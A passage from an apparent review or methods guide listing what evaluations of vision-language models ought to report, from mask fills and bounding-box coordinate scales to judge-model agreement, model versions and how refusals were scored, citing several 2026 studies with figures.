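- The fill, size and placement of every mask. In *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), changing the fill from grey to black or an average colour moved accuracy by only about a point. But in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), replacing grey with blur raised a score for how well the visible pixels preserved an encoder's output from 0.74 to 0.92.
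- The coordinate format, the conversion and the treatment of invalid boxes. *LookAnything* (2026) lists pixels for Qwen2.5-VL, a 0–1000 scale for Qwen3-VL, and the same scale with the vertical coordinate first for Gemini. When *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) asked Gemini 4 for pixels, it mixed two scales. On one set of images, it found 27% of the targets with every reply read as pixels, 38% with every reply read as 0–1000, and 53% with the scale chosen reply by reply.
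- What "without the image" meant. Lan and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost to chance when they left the image out, but usually stayed well above chance with a black or blurred one.
- How the evaluator made and checked the edits, and how many failed. Wen and colleagues repeated their object-removal test with a second image editor to check that the result didn't depend on the first.
- The judge model, its prompt and its agreement with people on the run that produced the scores. In *KnowVis* (2026), rerunning the same judge with the same settings lowered its agreement with people from 0.82 to 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.
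- The exact model version, provider and access date, along with the prompt, image resolution and reasoning setting. NAAIMES warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
- The number of refusals and unreadable replies, and how the evaluator scored them. Counting such replies as wrong lowered one text-only model in the chest X-ray audit from 55.3% to 49.8%.
- The result of every test on every question, so that others can cross-tabulate them.
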